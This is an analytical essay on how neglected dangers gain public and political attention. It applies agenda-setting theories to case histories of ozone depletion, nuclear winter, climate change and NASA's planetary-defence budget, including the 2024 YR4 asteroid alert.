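Public worry about a danger does not always lead to a law. In a 1984 book on how issues reach the American government's agenda, the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely independent "streams". The problem stream contains conditions that officials have come to see as needing action. The policy stream contains solutions that specialists have developed, often years earlier. The politics stream contains elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A change in the problem or politics stream can open a "policy window", a usually brief chance for advocates to bring all three together.

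Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the sudden events that can open a policy window. He defined a focusing event as one that is rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to the public and officials at almost the same time. In his 1997 book, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event's influence depended partly on whether organised advocates were ready to use it.

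Suppose a laboratory accident infects twelve people after the minister has shelved her bill on laboratory inspections. If her officials have a finished draft and an election is near, she might pass the bill within weeks. If nobody has drafted anything, she will probably announce an inquiry, and voters may have lost interest by the time it reports.

An extinction-level disaster would come too late to serve as a focusing event, so advocates have to rely on smaller accidents, near misses or substitutes such as films. Kingdon and Birkland's work suggests that even a real disaster may have little effect unless a remedy has already been prepared.

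Kingdon's theory is easy to fit to past cases, because anyone can identify an open policy window once a law has passed. For a fairer test, researchers would list the dangers for which specialists already have a detailed proposal, then wait for accidents. If dangers without a proposal led to new laws as often as those with one, Kingdon would be wrong about the policy stream.

### Long quiet and sudden change

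Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in a 1993 book on American politics, explained why policy may stay nearly the same for decades and then change quickly. A small circle of officials, companies and experts often controls an issue, helped by a favourable image of it, as when nuclear power was seen as a source of cheap energy. Critics rarely win inside that circle and do better by changing the image or taking the dispute elsewhere, such as to the courts or another committee. Each success draws in more outsiders, so policy can change rapidly before a new arrangement becomes stable.

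This theory of punctuated equilibrium predicts that yearly changes in government budgets will include many tiny changes and a few enormous ones, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would produce. Baumgartner, Jones and their colleagues later found this pattern in American federal spending. If officials had adjusted steadily to new information, there would have been more moderate changes. But many kinds of delay and resistance could produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that images and changes of venue are the cause. It also doesn't show when a neglected risk will gain attention.

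### Expert networks

Epistemic communities may explain cases where governments act without much public alarm. The political scientist Peter Haas used the term for networks of professionals who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Officials who don't understand a technical problem ask these experts for advice. The experts then shape how officials see the problem, and some take government posts where they can keep pressing for action.

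Haas studied efforts to control pollution in the Mediterranean and found that the countries where ecologists and marine scientists gained the most influence became the strongest supporters of controls. His theory predicts that governments with the same evidence will act differently depending on whether members of an expert network have influence inside them. However, a government that already wants to act may be more likely to hire those experts, so researchers need to check whether the experts' influence came before the government's desire to act.

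Expert networks might explain government spending on asteroids, but they should have less influence when specialists disagree about a danger's causes or size, because officials can then choose the advice they prefer.

### What remains when attention fades

Most of these theorists expect intense attention to be brief, but they disagree about its lasting effects. Downs believed that agencies and programmes created during the alarm "almost always persist", and that a problem the public has discovered gets more attention on average than one it never noticed. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the government created for its War on Poverty in the 1960s. It turned out to be a poor example, because Congress replaced the office within three years of his article and abolished its successor in 1981. Some of the office's programmes, such as Head Start for preschool children, did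 survive in other departments.

Peters and Hogwood tested Downs's cycle by counting changes to American federal organisations (*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, 1985). These changes peaked during the period of greatest public concern or immediately after it. So even brief public concern can lead government to create an agency, though a count of organisations can't show whether they reduced the danger.

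Baumgartner and Jones gave these institutions a larger role than Downs did. In their account, a body founded in a burst of enthusiasm may control policy for decades after the public loses interest. It may also come to protect an industry, as critics said of the agencies that promoted nuclear power.

Kuran and Sunstein worried that policies can outlast the evidence for them. Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to cleaning up waste sites by 1994, well after studies had cast doubt on the danger at Love Canal. People who doubt an established policy may stay silent because speaking up would make them unpopular and probably change nothing. An agency's survival is therefore weak evidence that the risk it handles is serious.

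To find out what a burst of attention achieved, researchers would need to track news coverage and government spending for perhaps a decade after the peak. The burst had a lasting effect on policy if spending continues after coverage falls, but little lasting effect if both return to their old levels. An agency that outlasts the burst could raise later attention, because its reports give journalists new stories, or lower it, because people who believe the government is dealing with a danger have less reason to worry about it.

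## Case histories of ozone loss, nuclear winter and climate change

Between 1974 and 1988, atmospheric scientists warned the public that industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer, that smoke from a nuclear war could block the sun, and that carbon dioxide was warming the climate. Some of them worked on more than one of these problems. The chemist Paul Crutzen studied ozone and then the smoke from nuclear war, and the climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in public about both nuclear winter and global warming. The cases are easier to compare than most because similar scientists used similar methods and addressed much the same public. But governments signed a treaty on ozone within 13 years, nuclear winter dropped out of the headlines after about three, and the dispute over climate change has lasted for decades.

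### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift upwards. Strong ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

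Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and the United States banned CFCs from most of them in 1978, before anyone had measured any ozone loss and while manufacturers still disputed the theory that CFCs would cause it. In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over their station each October had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s, which no model had predicted. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halving their use of the main CFCs by 1999, and later amendments turned the cut into a ban.

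The sociologist Ungar (2000), in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, asked why the public understood and feared ozone loss but not climate change. He assumed that most people know little science and have few reasons to learn more, so a warning has to fit what they already know. Ozone loss had a bridging metaphor, a familiar image that explains an unfamiliar danger. People could picture a hole in a protective layer and see why it was bad without knowing any chemistry. Ozone loss also became what Ungar called a "hot crisis", because the risk seemed immediate and touched everyday life. In his view, climate change had neither advantage.

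The image of a "hole" in the ozone layer caught public attention although it was inaccurate. *Ozone Hole* (2019), an encyclopedia entry, describes the change as a seasonal thinning of the layer. *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*, an article in the Spanish magazine Mètode, says that many people think the famous picture of a dark patch over the South Pole is real, when it is a graphic made from numerical data.

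The same article gives the main rival explanation, which is about industry. Only a few companies made CFCs, and at first they questioned the science. But some substitutes already existed, switching to them did not transform the business, and the same companies could profit from developing new substitutes. Consumers gave up almost nothing by replacing a spray can with a pump or a roll-on.

These explanations conflict less than they seem, because Ungar was mainly explaining public concern, while the rival explanation mainly concerns political action. The image of a hole can't have caused the American ban on CFC sprays, which came seven years before anyone reported one. The link to skin cancer fits the dates better, and so does the spray can, which connected a remote chemical process to a household product. But cheap substitutes can't have been enough on their own. European manufacturers could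 have switched to the same propellants, yet in 1980 the European Community required only a 30% cut in the use of CFCs in sprays. The United States, where consumers had been more alarmed, went further.

The hole probably added urgency to the treaty talks, but it did not yet prove the theory. Scientists were still arguing about its cause when governments signed the protocol in September 1987. The first results from the research flights that tied the hole to chlorine came out two weeks later.

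### How nuclear winter reached the public

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues argued that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs by throwing up enough dust to darken the planet. Two years later Crutzen and another chemist, John Birks, estimated how much smoke the fires of a nuclear war would produce. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known as TTAPS after their initials, then used a computer model to estimate the smoke's effects. Soot is dark, so it absorbs sunlight high in the air and leaves the ground below cold. If it rises above the rain clouds, it may stay there for months.

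*Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019) quotes the group's main result that, in many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, average light levels fell to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C.

A nuclear weapons laboratory also found that nuclear war could cause the severe cooling that critics later treated as a peace campaigner's exaggeration. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) describes an internal study that the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory completed in August 1983. The researchers assumed that about 6,300 warheads would explode, with a total force of 5,300 megatons. They found that light at the surface of the Northern Hemisphere could fall by 90% or more, and that continental land could cool by up to 30°C. They listed many uncertainties but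 described their results as in "qualitative accord" with those of TTAPS. Their study also makes it hard to believe that the Soviet KGB created the myth of nuclear winter, as Matt Ridley repeats in a column. That claim comes from a Russian defector, who relied on what colleagues had told him and on research at a Russian spy school.

The smoke calculations of 1982 were known mostly to specialists. The public heard about nuclear winter when Sagan took it up, with help from the organisers of a scientific conference planned for autumn 1983. According to Reason's critical article *Nuclear Winter* (1985), they hired a public-relations agency that April to publicise the issue. On 30 October, the day before the conference opened, Sagan's article appeared in Parade, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. More than 10 million Americans received it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl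 Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. The cover showed the Earth in grey shadow, dotted with snow, with a question about whether nuclear war would be the end of the world. The group's paper came out in Science on 23 December, nearly eight weeks later.

Sagan was already famous as the presenter of the television series *Cosmos*. According to Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*, Sagan opened his talk at the conference, on Halloween, by wishing he had only a ghost story to tell. For a time the nuclear winter theory was on front pages around the world.

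Sagan (1983) also gave readers of *Nuclear Winter* a remedy. He pointed out that the world had fewer than 3,000 cities of 100,000 or more people, so the existing arsenals were far larger than deterrence required. The physicist Spencer Weart writes in his history *The Discovery of Global Warming* that the scientists announced their results explicitly to promote arms control.

### A prepared audience and a hostile government

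Much of the evidence about how people received the warning comes from those who gave it. Schoch-Spana's team, at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wanted to learn how to warn people about global biological catastrophes. In April and May 2018 they interviewed by phone experts who had warned of earlier dangers: seven on nuclear winter, seven on bioterrorism and six on climate change. They found the experts through background reading and snowball sampling, in which each contact suggests others. The interviews usually lasted an hour and covered the experts' motives, sources of influence, methods and setbacks. The team then looked for recurring themes in the transcripts.

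These interviews are useful for collecting explanations but are weak evidence for testing them. The nuclear winter scientists were recalling events from about 35 years earlier, and most interviewees had developed or promoted the warning they were discussing. Sagan, the most important witness, had died in 1996. Snowball sampling also tends to find people who know one another and may share the same version of events. Because the team chose only dangers that had reached the public, it could not compare them with warnings that had failed to do so. The interviews are therefore more reliable on what happened to the scientists than on why the public responded. The team's written background also needs checking, since it gives the gap between the Parade and Science articles as two months in one place and three in another.

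One interviewee thought the environmental movement had "primed" people to believe that a war could damage nature on a large scale. Another said of the antinuclear mood, "It was in the air." Other evidence supports them. The climate scientist Alan Robock told Science Friday about massive demonstrations against nuclear weapons at the time. The Nuclear Freeze campaign was already asking both superpowers to stop testing and producing them, and the television film *The Day After* reached a huge audience three weeks after Sagan's article. The American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022) traces worries about what hydrogen bombs might do to the environment back to the 1950s. So nuclear winter arrived when a movement already had supporters and a demand, conditions that make an issue more likely to advance under Kingdon's theory of policy windows. We therefore can't tell how much attention nuclear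 winter would have won in a calmer decade.

The interviewees disagreed about whether the global scale of nuclear winter helped it win attention. One remembered a chill at a 1989 presentation to the United Nations General Assembly, when delegates from countries far from any target realised that they too might suffer. Another, who worked in medicine and humanitarian aid, thought people reacted more strongly to instant death in firestorms than to a later famine. Nuclear winter was "gilding the lily" for audiences who had already heard a great deal about nuclear war.

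The Reagan administration had strong reasons to dislike the theory. The administration was expanding the American arsenal, and in March 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned missile shield. Three of the TTAPS authors worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director feared antagonising the administration. Smithsonian magazine reports that he dropped his objections to their work only after Sagan intervened. One scientist told Schoch-Spana's team that a NASA administrator had called him the night before a 1982 conference and told him not to present his findings. Another said that the Defense Nuclear Agency had withdrawn a grant because his research "supported nuclear winter theory".

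These are the scientists' own accounts, but they are consistent with one another. The pressure did not keep nuclear winter out of the news, though it may have limited later research. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, concluded that political interests seemed to have influenced both some of the assumptions in the models and the criticisms of them.

By early 1985 the administration was not denying the effect. A National Academy of Sciences panel had backed the theory in December 1984, and in March the Pentagon released a study accepting that smoke might push temperatures worldwide below freezing. The Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study* describes the congressional hearing that followed. Sagan said he would give the study a D if a student had written it. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, replied that he wouldn't give Sagan's testimony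 even an F. Perle argued that deterring a nuclear war was the surest way to prevent a nuclear winter, and that the finding therefore strengthened the case for the administration's existing strategy, including missile defence.

Reagan had reasoned similarly a month earlier, while explaining why the United States needed a defence against missiles. In an interview in the archives of the Reagan Library (1985), he said nuclear winter was "possible", recalling that a volcano in the 1800s had brought snow in July and asking what a whole nuclear exchange might do.

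Sagan and the administration therefore agreed that the danger might be real but drew opposite conclusions. Officials also did little to prepare for nuclear winter. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* quotes a federal civil defence agency spokesman acknowledging that the agency had not examined the long-range implications.

### "Nuclear autumn" and the cost to Sagan

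The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single average column of air, without oceans, winds or seasons. By 1986 Schneider and his colleague Starley Thompson had used a three-dimensional model that included all three, and it produced much milder cooling. In the journal Foreign Affairs, they gave the original apocalyptic conclusions a "vanishingly low level of probability", a phrase Ridley quotes. They called the more likely outcome "nuclear autumn" but still expected serious climate effects.

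Scientists were closer to agreement at this point than they appeared to the public. Schoch-Spana and colleagues describe a large international project that began publishing in 1985 and led to growing agreement that the theory was valid. Michael MacCracken, who co-wrote the Livermore study, told the documentary makers Retro Report that the dispute was about "nuance and intensity" rather than whether the effect was real. But in December 1986 CBS presented two opposing camps, one predicting nuclear winter and the other a nuclear fall that would be severe but survivable. The physicist Frank von Hippel thought much of the public concluded the danger was exaggerated and stopped worrying.

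Von Hippel's impression is plausible, but it was not based on a poll. Relations between the superpowers were also improving, so coverage of nuclear winter might have fallen even if every scientist had supported the first forecast.

The scientists made the correction more damaging by leading with extreme cases. TTAPS used a war of 5,000 megatons as its main scenario. A companion paper by the biologist Paul Ehrlich and others, including Sagan, assumed 10,000 because its authors "wished to impress decision-makers" with the long-term effects. When the models improved and the estimates fell, this normal revision looked like a retreat.

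Sagan's reputation also suffered. Smithsonian magazine notes that he was not a major scientific contributor to the TTAPS paper, but the public associated the theory with him alone, so its opinion of him affected its opinion of the science. One of Schoch-Spana's interviewees said that having Sagan as the face of nuclear winter "automatically made people suspect it". Because he went to Parade first, critics could also argue that he had bypassed the normal checks on new research.

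In January 1991 Carl Sagan, the best-known proponent of the nuclear winter theory, warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. The smoke darkened the sky over the Gulf, but most of it stayed low and the wider cooling did not occur. This did not refute nuclear winter, because oil wells in a desert burn differently from cities, but it made Sagan look unreliable and gave his critics a better argument. The following year the members of the National Academy of Sciences declined to elect him, and many colleagues blamed resentment of his fame.

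Sagan's role in publicizing nuclear winter shows how hard it is to judge an advocate's overall effect, because we can't test what would have happened with a different spokesman. The theory might have stayed in specialist journals without him, but it might also have kept more of its credibility after 1986 if its spokesman had been more cautious.

### Did it change Gorbachev or Reagan?

The best evidence that nuclear winter influenced Soviet policy comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, quotes an August 1994 interview in which Gorbachev described taking control of the nuclear button. He said he already knew "the report on 'nuclear winter'". But he also mentioned the size of the arsenal, and he believed a thousandth of it could destroy all living things. He did not say the report had changed any decision.

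The evidence that nuclear winter influenced Gorbachev is weaker. Smithsonian magazine and Schoch-Spana and colleagues both report that he named Sagan or nuclear winter as an influence when he met Reagan in 1988, but neither quotes a record of the meeting. Even if he did say it, he may have been paying a compliment, and the two leaders had already signed their treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles in December 1987.

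Gorbachev had other reasons to want disarmament. Zubok emphasises that Gorbachev needed to stop the arms race to reform the Soviet economy, and feared SDI would start an expensive new round. The Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986 then made nuclear danger real to Soviet leaders in a way that no model had. Zubok adds that the Politburo had accepted since the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war. American analysts at the time could not tell how far nuclear winter had affected Soviet leaders. In a December 1984 assessment, included in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*, they wrote that the leaders' private perceptions "are not known".

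Reagan's views also had earlier roots. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, quotes him declaring in April 1982, 18 months before Sagan's article, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". We can show that both leaders knew about nuclear winter and took it seriously, but not that either would have acted differently if he had never heard of it.

Nuclear winter had little lasting effect on government and never got the kind of permanent agency that Downs expected a burst of attention to produce. Federal agencies completed a joint study in 1988 that projected "severe disruption" of food production and distribution (National Security Archive, 2022). Congress required another study in its defence law for 2021 (Unredacted, *Weekend Read Documents from the Origin of Nuclear Winter Theory*, 2022). A National Academies committee wrote in 2023 that it knew of no extensive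 government study of the effects of soot from nuclear explosions (quoted by Energy Skeptic).

The danger of nuclear winter remains. Newer models by Toon and Robock indicate that even a war between India and Pakistan could reduce crop yields and cause starvation around the world.

### Climate change before and after 1988

In the 1890s the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius proposed that burning fossil fuels could warm the Earth. From the late 1950s, measurements in Hawaii showed that carbon dioxide was building up in the air. In 1981 James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA reported in Science that the Earth had warmed by 0.4°C over the past century, which matched their calculations of the greenhouse effect. The finding did not start a lasting public debate.

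On 23 June 1988, during an unusually hot American summer, Hansen told a Senate committee that "the greenhouse effect has been detected, and it is changing our climate now". Newspaper coverage rose sharply. Hundreds of scientists met in Toronto that year and called on governments to cut emissions. Governments also set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which still publishes regular assessments of the science.

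Hansen had given much of this message seven years earlier, so the heat probably made a large difference. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the notes to David Lipsky's book on climate denial, discusses a popular belief that the hearing's organisers picked a summer date for dramatic effect. The Washington Post concluded in 2015 that a bill's timetable had determined the date and that the high temperature was a coincidence. If that is right, the warning owed part of its success to chance.

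The science had also changed since 1981. In 1985 researchers found that other gases, including CFCs, together mattered as much as carbon dioxide, so warming could arrive twice as fast as expected. Concern about ozone may have helped too, since people had just learned that industrial gases could damage the whole atmosphere.

Attention surged even though experts disagreed. Schneider, who was worried about warming himself, hesitated over Hansen's claim that the human effect was already visible in the temperature record. Other scientists doubted the models. One of Schoch-Spana's interviewees remembered having to "push the model" to make it reproduce even the present climate, which gave little confidence in its predictions for doubled carbon dioxide.

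Coverage of climate change fell after the summer of 1988, which looks like Downs's issue-attention cycle. But the weather cooled at about the same time as people began to see what cutting emissions would cost, so it is unclear which caused the decline. Unlike nuclear winter, climate change kept returning to the news, because of new IPCC reports and repeated storms, fires and heat waves. Governments acted much more slowly than they had on ozone. A United Nations convention in 1992 set no binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set them for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it.

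Ungar's explanation covers only some of this. The New York Times' *Losing Earth* (2019) points out that "greenhouse effect" is itself a metaphor, dating from the early 1900s, and that the basic science is simple, since more carbon dioxide in the air makes the planet warmer. So climate change did have a familiar image, but the image may not have suggested danger, because a greenhouse is a pleasant place where plants grow well. Arrhenius thought that warming might be beneficial. A hole in a protective layer implies harm without further explanation, and a useful bridging metaphor may need to imply harm as well as be easy to understand.

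Many people made sense of climate change by borrowing a better image, the hole in the ozone layer. Surveys in Spain found that 59% of people in 2000 and 71% in 2013 agreed that the hole caused climate change, according to the article in Mètode. Much of the population also named cancer as the main threat to health from climate change. An image can evidently spread concern about a danger while teaching people the wrong cause. Someone who blames the ozone hole for climate change might think that giving up spray cans would help.

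Climate change was less immediate than ozone loss or nuclear winter. One interviewee who had grown up during the Cold War said that nuclear war could have happened the next day, but nobody expected global warming to kill them tomorrow. Others noted that many of the first people it harmed lived in poor and distant countries.

The remedy was also far more expensive. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, but coal companies could not easily sell a substitute for coal, so they had a strong reason to keep fighting. Schoch-Spana and colleagues cite a study of 224 publications on climate change by conservative American think tanks between 1990 and 1997. Of these, 159 sought to discredit the prevailing arguments for climate change. Some of these opponents had earlier fought the idea of nuclear winter. Smithsonian magazine reports that supporters of SDI founded the George C. Marshall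 Institute in 1984 and pressed news outlets to "balance" critical stories with favourable ones. The institute later used the same tactics against climate science.

*Losing Earth* calls the fossil-fuel industry "a common boogeyman" in explanations of why nobody acted. The dates give some support to that scepticism. The industry's campaign produced most of its material after 1990, so it can help explain the slow progress since then, but not why the warnings of 1979 or 1981 had so little effect.

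### Which factors the comparison can separate

| | Ozone loss | Nuclear winter | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | The spray can; from 1985, a hole in a protective layer | A dark, frozen Earth | A greenhouse; from 1988, heat waves and storms |
| Agreement | Disputed in the 1970s; firm on CFCs by the late 1980s | Wide agreement by 1985 that the effect was possible; public dispute over its severity from 1986 | Incomplete in 1988; increasingly firm in IPCC reports from 1990 |
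| Champion | Molina and Rowland, neither of them a celebrity | Sagan, the best-known scientist in America | Hansen in 1988; later the IPCC |
| Opponents | A few manufacturers, which eventually gave way | The Reagan administration and supporters of SDI | Fossil-fuel companies, think tanks and some governments |
| Available remedy | Substitutes, at low cost | Deep cuts in arsenals, which rival powers had to agree on | Replacing most of the world's energy supply |
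| Political action | Binding treaty in 1987 | Hearings and studies, but no treaty or agency of its own | Weak treaty in 1992; slow and uneven cuts since |

Three cases can't isolate the effects of five factors, but they rule out some simple explanations. Nuclear winter had a frightening image and a famous champion, and these were not enough to produce political action. Expert agreement isn't enough either, since the IPCC's conclusions became firmer for decades while global emissions kept rising. A danger can also become news without expert agreement. Sagan and Hansen both made headlines while their colleagues were still arguing.

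In these cases, strong political action goes with a cheap remedy, but the table can't show whether the low cost mattered more than the weak opposition. The two are closely related, because CFC manufacturers gave way partly once they could profit from substitutes. Separating them would require a case in which the remedy was cheap but strongly opposed, or costly but unopposed.

The columns are less useful for explaining attention, because all three dangers received it. Comparing earlier and later warnings about the same danger is more informative. When Crutzen and Birks described the smoke from a nuclear war in 1982, few people outside science noticed, even though the antinuclear movement was already large. A year later the danger had a memorable name, with a celebrity and a public-relations agency promoting it, and it was on front pages. Hansen's 1981 warning about global warming faded, but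 the one he gave during the heat of 1988 held people's attention.

TTAPS added temperature estimates to the earlier work on smoke, and the evidence for warming was stronger in 1988 than in 1981, so neither pair is a clean test. But in both cases coverage grew far more than the evidence did, which would be hard to explain if journalists and the public had been responding only to the evidence.

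## Case histories of asteroids, pandemics and volcanoes

No industry profits from asteroids or volcanoes, and few companies gain from pandemics, so governments that prepare for them face less of the organised opposition that slowed action on climate change. This makes it easier to study two other influences: whether people saw an event that made the danger seem real, and whether an official body was responsible for dealing with it. Yearly government budgets are a useful measure of the attention each risk receives.

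### How asteroids became a legal duty

When Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed in 1980 that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, hardly anyone was searching for objects that might hit the Earth. The theory gave the danger a famous precedent, but NASA paid for no sustained search in the 1980s. Geologists later identified a matching crater, about 180 km wide, buried in Mexico.

Congress became interested in asteroids after near misses and a distant collision, according to the timeline in The Planetary Society's *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*. An asteroid passed close to the Earth in 1989, and the following year Congress ordered a study of how to look for others. In July 1994 more than 20 fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks that amateurs could see through small telescopes. Members of the House then called for a survey of objects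 at least 1 km across, which could do damage worldwide, and NASA began one in 1998.

In December 2004 astronomers briefly estimated a nearly 3% chance that Apophis, an asteroid more than 300 metres across, would hit the Earth in 2029. A year later Congress told NASA to find 90% of nearby objects at least 140 metres across by 2020.

The law provided no money for the search. For the next five years, the search received less than $4 million a year, which was below the travel budget for NASA headquarters staff (Dreier, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, 2019). NASA missed the deadline, and by April 2025 it had found an estimated 45% of the objects (NASA Office of Inspector General, *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy*, 2025).

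### What moved NASA's budget

The table shows NASA's funding for planetary defence, its term for finding dangerous asteroids and comets and learning to deflect them. The figures up to 2020 are Dreier's, and the 2020 figure is a House proposal. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported the figures for 2022 and 2023, and the rest come from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). NASA's fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

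| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Received ($ million) | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4.1 | 3.3 | |
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | White House plans to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | Chelyabinsk explosion |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | NASA plans to move an asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
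| 2015 | 40 | 40 | |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 | NASA opens a planetary defence office |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | Congress adds money for a deflection test |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | Congress adds more |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | NASA formally proposes the test |
| 2020 | 150 | 160 | |
| 2022 | – | 166 | Deflection test succeeds |
| 2023 | – | 138 | NASA delays its asteroid-hunting telescope |
| 2024 | – | 296.7 | Work on the telescope speeds up |
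| 2026 | 304.2 | – | Request follows the alert over asteroid 2024 YR4 |
| 2028 (projected) | 81.0 | – | Telescope due to be in space |

The explosion over Chelyabinsk is the best test of whether events changed funding. On 15 February 2013 a rock 18 metres across blew up above this Russian city with the force of 30 atomic bombs, injuring more than 1,000 people. Drivers' dashboard cameras recorded it, and the videos spread worldwide. The budget doubled the next year, but Dreier notes that the White House had already settled on the $40 million request before the explosion.

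Chelyabinsk probably did little to make Congress more willing to approve the increase. Congress had provided little more than a third of the request for 2011, but it had already met the 2012 request in full before the explosion.

Dreier attributes the increases to officials who needed asteroids for other purposes. In 2010 the Obama administration cancelled NASA's return to the Moon and proposed sending astronauts to an asteroid, which would require a list of asteroids to choose from. The 2014 budget request included a plan to tow a small asteroid to the Moon for astronauts to explore. Both budget documents listed these missions as a reason to search for asteroids.

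NASA's DART deflection test, which changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, had local backers. Congress started funding DART two years before NASA formally proposed it. Dreier thinks this was probably because the Maryland laboratory managing the project had no other planetary mission to follow the one it was finishing.

Dreier works for the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, and he infers officials' motives from timing and official wording. A National Research Council report published in early 2010 also made a scientific case for more money, so astronauts were not the only reason for the first increase. Still, his summary that "External events drive policy" while "Internal events drive funding" fits the table well.

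Films explain government support for asteroid detection even less than events do. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out in 1998, the year the survey began, but the House had called for the survey four years earlier. Spending then stayed at a few million dollars a year for over a decade. *Don't Look Up*, a satire about a comet, came out in December 2021. The next proposed budget would have cut $143 million from the planned asteroid-hunting telescope, NEO Surveyor.

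The totals also exaggerate how much attention the search itself received. Most of the growth since 2016 paid for two spacecraft. Without them, the programme received $40.5 million in 2014 and $41.0 million in 2024, a fall of about a quarter after inflation. The drop projected for 2028 is similarly misleading, because a telescope costs much less to run than to build. But the Inspector General warns that there may be no further planetary defence missions after the telescope.

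### How much an owner protects a risk

NASA opened its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. Officials justified it by citing a 2014 audit that found one executive running a loose collection of projects. The change made an office with its own budget responsible for the asteroid threat, and that office has lasted through several changes of government.

It has also remained weak, with only one full-time civil servant in May 2025. Its missions competed for money with Mars rovers and other projects that scientists ranked higher, and it struggled for years to get NEO Surveyor funded. A 2019 National Academies study and the support of NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, ended the impasse, according to *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*.

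Even then, NASA proposed cutting $143 million from the telescope's budget. The Planetary Society's *NASA's FY 2023 budget* reports that NASA blamed the cut partly on the rising cost of bringing rocks back from Mars. The telescope's launch slipped from 2026 to 2028, and its estimated cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

Public support did not prevent the delay. The Inspector General cites a 2023 Pew survey in which six in ten Americans called monitoring asteroids a top priority for NASA. Respondents were answering a closed question about what one agency should do, so their answers are weak evidence of whether voters would punish anyone for neglecting asteroids.

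### The alert over asteroid 2024 YR4

The warning system turned one asteroid into world news. In December 2024 a telescope network found 2024 YR4, an object about 60 metres across that could devastate a city. NASA's software identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032. NASA's rules already required it to notify the government of any object more than 10 metres across with at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. In late January 2025 the estimate passed 1%, and an international network of astronomers sent the United Nations its first formal asteroid warning. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) notes that the procedure had existed for more than a decade.

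The estimated chance that the asteroid would hit the Earth rose to 3.1% in February and then fell to 0.0004%, according to Payload's *Congress Examines NASA's Planetary Protection Duty*. The rise was a normal result of better measurements, not a change in the asteroid's path, though it looked alarming. Suppose the asteroid might cross anywhere along a line 100 times as wide as the Earth, with each point equally likely. The Earth covers one hundredth of the line, so the chance of impact is 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. If a few more observations then shorten the line so that the Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls almost to zero.

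Apophis was several times wider than 2024 YR4 and its estimated chance of impact reached a similar peak, but it received far less coverage. That peak came on 27 December 2004, the day after the Indian Ocean tsunami. The lack of coverage fits Hilgartner and Bosk's theory that public attention has room for only a limited number of problems at once, although in 2004 there was also no formal alert procedure to give reporters a story.

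The new alert brought political attention. *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* describes a House hearing in May 2025 at which both parties strongly supported planetary defence. Later that month the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47% while slightly increasing funding for planetary defence.

The alert probably doesn't explain this exception. The same request increased funding for Dragonfly, a spacecraft bound for one of Saturn's moons that was also under construction, and cancelled a spacecraft's planned visit to Apophis, an asteroid that will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth in April 2029. A White House newly worried about asteroids would probably have kept the Apophis mission.

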